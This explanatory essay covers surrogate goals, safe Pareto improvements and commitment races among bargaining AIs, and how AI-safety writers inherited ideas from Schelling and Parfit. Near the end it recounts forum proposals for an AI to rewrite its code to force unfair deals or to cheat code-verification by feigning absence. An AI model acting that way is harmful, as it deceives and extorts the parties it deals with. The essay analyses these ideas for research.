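Nobody has shown how to rule out incompatible commitments, so some researchers try to make them less harmful. One proposal is surrogate goals, which draw threats away from what an agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post.

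Baumann's example of the button that destroys Bob's $10,000 can illustrate the idea. Suppose Bob lets an AI bargain for him, and it gives in to Alice's demand for $1,000 nine times in ten. If it refuses, Alice presses the button, which costs her $500. Bob now changes the AI so that it treats the deletion of a worthless file as slightly worse than the loss of his $10,000. Deleting the file would cost Alice $400.

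| | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens the money** | $850 | $1,900 |
| **Alice threatens the file** | $860 | $900 |

Alice does slightly better by threatening the file. Bob still pays as often as before, but when his AI refuses, he loses only a file he never cared about. The surrogate goal prevents the worst outcome without requiring Alice and Bob to agree on what counts as a threat. It doesn't stop extortion, though, and Bob would do better still if nobody threatened him.

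The method fails if the AI takes threats to the file less seriously than threats to the money. If it gave in only half the time, threatening the file would be worth $300 to Alice, so she would go back to threatening the money. She therefore has to believe that the AI really cares about the file and will concede as much as it would have before.

### The demand game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalised this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, though Oesterheld and Conitzer also count a change that leaves everyone equally well off. The improvement is *safe* if it is certain, so that nobody has to estimate how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

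In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or yield it, and each can raise an army or not. If both demand the desert with armies, they fight a devastating war. If neither has an army, conflicting demands do no serious harm. A country with an army can invade one without. The payoffs below are illustrative numbers that fit this description, with Aliceland's listed first.

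| | Army, demands | Army, yields | No army, demands | No army, yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demands** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −6 | 5, −6 |
| **Army, yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −6 | 5, −6 |
| **No army, demands** | −6, 5 | −6, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yields** | −6, 5 | −6, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one. This puts them in the upper left part of the table, which is a game of Chicken. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts more than its own, and neither parliament can say how likely war is.

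The parliaments can do better by giving their representatives new instructions. Neither representative may raise an army, and each must treat conflicting demands as worth −5, although they are really worth 1 to each country. Each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise a country that kept its army could invade the other.

The representatives now face the same payoffs as in the original game of Chicken, so they should demand and yield exactly as they would have with armies. Each outcome is worth the same to the two countries as before, except that harmless conflicting demands, worth 1 to each, replace a war worth −5 to each.

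If the representatives played the equilibrium in which both choose at random, each would demand the desert one time in six and they would clash one time in 36. The new instructions would then raise each country's expected payoff from about 0.83 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these figures, because they know that the new instructions will make both countries better off if there would have been a war and will otherwise change nothing.

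This conclusion depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is plausible for representatives who care only about their instructions, but less so for those who remember that the war isn't real. Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement under these assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

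Later work has applied the idea more widely. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that someone who sets the rules for others can sometimes tell that one game is better than another without predicting how the players would act in either one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check only afterwards.

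### What remains unsolved

If both parties use a safe Pareto improvement, neither ends up worse off than it would have been with its original strategy, but this does not show that each party would choose to use one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied whether agents would do so when they submit computer programs that can read each other's code. If the programs make incompatible demands, they can renegotiate by looking for an outcome that is better for both agents than conflict.

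Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player always prefers a program that can renegotiate. Each can also secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the example with 100 units of computing power, the efficient divisions range from 50 units each to 100 for the first AI and none for the second. Renegotiation would therefore guarantee the first AI 50 units, but it would guarantee the second only that it avoids a loss from war. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this.

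In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes the questions that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still wants to answer. He thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help, but that this isn't certain enough for people to ignore the problem. The earlier results assume that all parties commit independently, but in a race one party may announce its commitment first to influence the others. They also assume that an agent can verify what another *would* have done in response to different commitments, which is harder than verifying what it does.

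The agents may also make higher demands because they know that conflict has become less harmful, just as people with insurance may take more risks. In the demand game, suppose Aliceland's representative knows that a clash is harmless, while Bobbesia's representative still treats it as war. Aliceland's representative will always demand the desert, so Bobbesia's will yield it and get 0. Bobbesia should therefore refuse the arrangement unless it can be sure that Aliceland won't demand more because of it.

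DiGiovanni distinguishes two precise versions of this condition. The first requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not the other party takes part in the arrangement. The second requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other party would not take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent meets the first version, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that the other party would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the second version is necessary.

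Agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the bargaining problem at another level. Two countries that agree to replace war with something less harmful still have to choose the replacement. For example, they could agree to accept the result of a simulated war, but they might disagree about how to set up the simulation.

Humans or early AIs could also rule out these arrangements by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

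DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has its surrogate goal would suffer if someone carried out a threat against that goal, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An agent that sets its demands first doesn't yet care about what others will threaten, so it could demand too much. If he is right, one of the main methods for limiting the damage from a commitment race must come early, when people and AIs understand it less well than they will later.

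### Testing language models

DiGiovanni plans to test whether current language models reason badly about these questions. He would look for models that recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or that fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. He would also check for models that misunderstand safe Pareto improvements or are overconfident about questions on which experts disagree. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between models that delegate to other models, and then to richer simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

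So far he reports only an informal impression that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. The plan took shape after a workshop in February 2026. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), workshop participants from outside the organisation stressed the value of testing models for unambiguously bad behaviour. A follow-up guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), discusses what should count as unambiguously bad.

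A model that recommends a rash commitment in such a test shows poor judgment, but this alone is not evidence of a commitment race. In a race, an agent commits *sooner* because it expects others to learn of its commitment or fears learning of theirs. An experiment could test this by telling some models that their opponent will see their commitment before choosing, and others that it won't. If both groups commit equally early, the prospect of influencing the opponent isn't making them hurry. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that people don't always respond to this incentive.

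DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. Today's models also usually can't bind themselves in a way another model could verify, and Kokotajlo's argument depends on that ability.

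## What AI-safety writers inherited and what they credited

The agents in a commitment race behave much like Schelling's bargainers, but *The Commitment Races problem* never mentions Schelling. AI-safety writers may have taken such ideas from his book, picked them up in conversation, or worked them out independently.

A citation is good evidence that a writer knew an earlier work, although the writer may have found it only after having the idea. If two texts share an unusual example, the later author probably got it from the earlier one, perhaps indirectly. A shared structure proves little by itself, because people who think carefully about the same problem can reach the same answer.

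The table shows how six ideas fare on these tests. One of the texts is a comment by the *LessWrong* contributor Wei Dai. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, his 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* described what later became updateless decision theory.

| Idea | Earlier source | AI-safety text | Credit given | Evidence of inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing out the steering wheel in Chicken | Kahn, 1965 | Kokotajlo | None in the post | Shared example |
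| A stranded driver whom nobody rescues because he wouldn't pay afterwards | Parfit, 1984 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Parfit's name is part of the problem's name | Citation and shared example |
| Acting on a disposition because it is useful to have | Gauthier | Yudkowsky and Soares | They list Gauthier among writers with similar ideas | Citation |
| Resisting threats whatever the cost | Parfit, 1984 | Kokotajlo | None in the post, but a reader quoted Parfit in the comments | Shared structure |
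| Gaining by being unable to receive messages | Schelling, 1956 and 1960 | Dai's comment, 2009 | Dai was replying to a review of Schelling's book | Citation |
| Becoming updateless as an early commitment | Garrabrant, Dai and Demski | Kokotajlo | He names all three | Citation |

### The steering wheel

Schelling's 1956 essay describes a driver who speeds up until he can't stop. In Kahn's 1965 version, the driver throws out the steering wheel, which is easier to picture and remember.

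By 2009, *LessWrong* members were using the example of a driver in Chicken who throws out his steering wheel, without saying where it came from. In a discussion of Schelling's book, one member recommended ripping out the steering wheel to make a commitment binding, and another replied that it helps to do so first. On 19 August that year, Yudkowsky argued that moving second is a disadvantage, because an opponent in Chicken can then always throw his steering wheel out of the window "and get away with it".

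Yudkowsky made his remark in an early discussion of what Kokotajlo later called commitment races. Kokotajlo first wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016, but he corrected the date after Dai pointed out related discussions from 2009. Schelling had already described a buyer and seller in the same position, bargaining by letter, in 1956.

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky also suggested that beings who had evolved to be crazy might manage to move first by crazy reasoning, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel and doesn't care what his opponent has decided. He thought this far too dangerous to try. He didn't mention Ellsberg, Schelling or Kahn, who had all described the same advantage of irrationality. AI-safety writers very probably got the steering wheel example from nuclear strategy, but their use of it is poor evidence that any of them had read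 Kahn.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's own version, the character is a driver whose car has broken down in the desert. The name "Parfit's hitchhiker" appears to come from *Good and Real* (Drescher, 2006), a book about paradoxes in physics and ethics. Drescher joined the discussions on *LessWrong* in August 2009. That month, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) already used the name as a standard one and grouped the case with variants of Newcomb's problem.

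In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the boxes. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Whatever the boxes contain, taking both brings $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) takes both. But people who take both get $11,000 on average, while people who take only the opaque box get $990,000.

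The stranger in Parfit's desert case is like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because he decides whether to help based on what he expects the driver to do later. By the time the driver is home, he has already been rescued, just as the money is already in the box. Once decision theorists saw this similarity, they could use Parfit's case to test any theory that applied to Newcomb's problem.

But Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to support a conclusion that Parfit did not draw from it. They give "Parfit's Hitchhiker" its own section, and argue for functional decision theory (FDT) partly on the grounds that its followers get home and pay. Parfit argued that the benefits of being disposed to pay don't show that paying is rational, though he allowed that there might be other reasons to think it is. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Gauthier on this point, and they credit him, but they cite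 his work from 1994, the year he gave up the view of threats closest to theirs.

### Schelling on LessWrong

*LessWrong* members knew Schelling's book well. The forum member cousin_it reviewed it in *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* (2009) and remarked that many readers would already have read it. The review quotes Schelling on penalties for paying blackmail.

It opens with two people who have parachuted separately into unknown mountains and must find each other. One announces by radio where he is and says his radio can send but not receive. The other can't negotiate a halfway meeting place, so he has to walk the whole distance. He later learns his partner broke the radio on purpose.

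In the comments, Dai applied this example to AIs that know each other's source code. Suppose one AI can prove to another what its code is, and the other can't credibly deny having received the proof. The first AI should then rewrite its code to accept only a deal that is unfair to the other, and prove that it has done so. If it does this first, Dai argued, the other AI has no choice but to accept.

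Another member replied that this assumes the other AI follows CDT, and that two such AIs would usually end up sabotaging each other. Yudkowsky added that the tactic fails if the first AI knows that most AIs would refuse the unfair deal, even if refusing would be ruinous for them. Members were discussing commitment races and extortion resistance in the comments on a review of Schelling's book ten years before Kokotajlo's post.

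This is the clearest evidence of a direct connection, through Dai, between Schelling and the later work. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Dai wrote that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress. Kokotajlo thanks Dai for helpful conversations but may never have seen the earlier thread.

Readers soon supplied some of the missing credit. One who had just started *The Strategy of Conflict* commented that its second chapter reminded him of many of the post's core ideas, and suggested that people look there for more. Another quoted several pages of Parfit on threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers, including the story of the slave and the coconut. Anyone who reads only the post can easily miss these references. The post has become a standard reference, and by May 2026 more than sixty later posts and comments had linked to it.

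### Why some of the credit is missing

Kokotajlo may have thought the basic ideas too familiar to need a source. By 1993, citation indexes showed that more than 1,350 publications had cited *The Strategy of Conflict*, according to a note published with Schelling's account of writing it. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* (Filan, 2018), another review on the forum, describes many of the book's ideas as "pretty widely known, especially in the rationalist community", meaning the circle around *LessWrong*. One example it gives is the value of being able to commit to acts that seem irrational.

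People in this circle even made commitments when playing games. Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend told him, in effect, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move," and he made the move anyway. He says this kind of commitment was normal and fun among rationalist players, though most people would probably call it unsporting.

Familiarity would also explain why Kokotajlo names Scott Garrabrant, Dai and Abram Demski but not Schelling. Their work on updateless agents was recent and little known outside the forum, so readers needed to be told about it. The forum's vocabulary may also have contributed, because members credit Schelling whenever they call an obvious place to meet or to settle a "Schelling point", but have no term bearing his name for gaining by giving up options.

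Filan thought fewer people had absorbed what Schelling says about threats and promises than other parts of the book. Each time someone keeps a promise, he gives others a reason to trust his next one. But a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, so others learn little about whether he would have done it. A reputation for carrying out threats is therefore harder to build. Filan also thought that people underestimated the importance of Schelling points when the parties can talk. Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they settled on different Schelling points.

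Informality probably also affected what these writers credited. Kokotajlo wanted feedback on his post and gave it no bibliography. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a formal paper and said that similar ideas had been explored by Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham, Dai, Drescher and Gauthier, and in Yudkowsky's own earlier work. But they were newcomers even to philosophy. Schwarz, who refereed the paper, described them as well-known figures from outside academia and wanted to explain why academic philosophers were slow to take up their theory.

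The third explanation, independent derivation, fits FDT better than it fits commitment races. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presented a forerunner of FDT under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He later recalled inventing it because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other would have to defect. His recollection agrees with the paper, though it could be mistaken. Dai also mentioned, in comments on the Schelling review, that Yudkowsky had an unpublished decision theory, so the theory can't have originated in that discussion.

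Someone who starts from Newcomb's problem can discover the value of commitment without reading Schelling. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of CDT would gladly bind himself to taking one box if he could do so before the predictor predicted his choice. Yudkowsky also claimed that followers of the older decision theories would, in many problems, choose to imitate a timeless agent if they could. Parfit had reached a similar result about the self-interest theory without imagining a predictor.

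FDT's core idea was probably developed independently of Schelling, and the philosophers whose work is closest to it mostly received credit. Kokotajlo's post relies much more on standard bargaining theory and doesn't name its sources, but the theory is familiar and the post is informal, which is enough to explain the omission.

### What AI-safety work added

Schelling's bargainers and Parfit's transparent people have to judge each other by words, looks and visible acts. AI-safety writers considered agents that can read or simulate each other's entire decision process. *Towards a New Decision Theory* asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which must choose an output given the AI's source code and a record of everything the AI has observed.

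The possibility of AIs reading each other's code also made credibility a technical problem. In the discussion of Schelling's book, Dai compared two trusted devices for proving what code an AI runs. One device passes the code to the other AI and confirms that it is genuine, so the first AI to commit itself to an unfair deal wins. The other device requires both AIs to submit a copy of the code and tells them only whether the copies match and are genuine. An AI that doesn't want to learn of an unfair commitment can refuse to submit a copy.

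The reviewer objected that an AI could still cheat by being "out of town" when the confirmation arrived. Its partner would then cooperate, while the cheat would play to win, treating the partner as having failed to prove its code. Dai responded by proposing a long exchange of messages, with a random element, in which each AI cooperates only after receiving enough of them. To cheat, an AI would have to guess exactly when to cut the connection, and a longer exchange makes a correct guess less likely.

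AI-safety writers also took seriously the possibility that an agent could commit itself to almost anything by editing its code. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself. Schelling had to invent his "cross my heart" culture to give people that ability. But an AI's code may not reveal whether its commitment will hold. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined an AI that throws away its steering wheel but has a friend ready to replace it.

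AI-safety writers also replaced the order in which agents act with the order in which they learn of each other's commitments. Schelling's buyer can learn of a commitment only after the seller has made it, but an AI may respond to one it has predicted. The agent that acts later can then move "logically first", as members put it in 2009.

This led Dai to a problem he called "stupid winners". If a powerful AI can simulate a weaker one but not the other way round, the powerful AI learns what the weaker one will do and has to adapt to it. Yudkowsky replied that extra computing power should never harm a rational agent, because the agent can always use less of it. Dai answered that this may not work, because opponents who reason the same way may also decide to use less, or may distrust an AI they can't simulate.

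Other members pointed out that moving second is often an advantage. A general does better if he knows the enemy's plan, and a player who can predict his opponent always wins at rock-paper-scissors. Buyers and sellers unsure of the market price may each want the other to name a figure first. Knowing what an opponent will do is a handicap only in games like Chicken, where the opponent gains by being predictable.

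FDT also changed what a target needs to resist a threat. Schelling's targets need a device such as a time lock, and Parfit's have to change themselves first. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent following FDT needs no binding precommitment, because it can adopt the best disposition when the occasion arises. Gauthier had said something similar about the toxin puzzle. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their contribution as a single rule that covers all such cases without special adjustments.

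Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements may depart furthest from Schelling in purpose. Schelling's bargainers bind their agents to get better terms, while Oesterheld and Conitzer's two parliaments bind theirs to make failing to agree less harmful.
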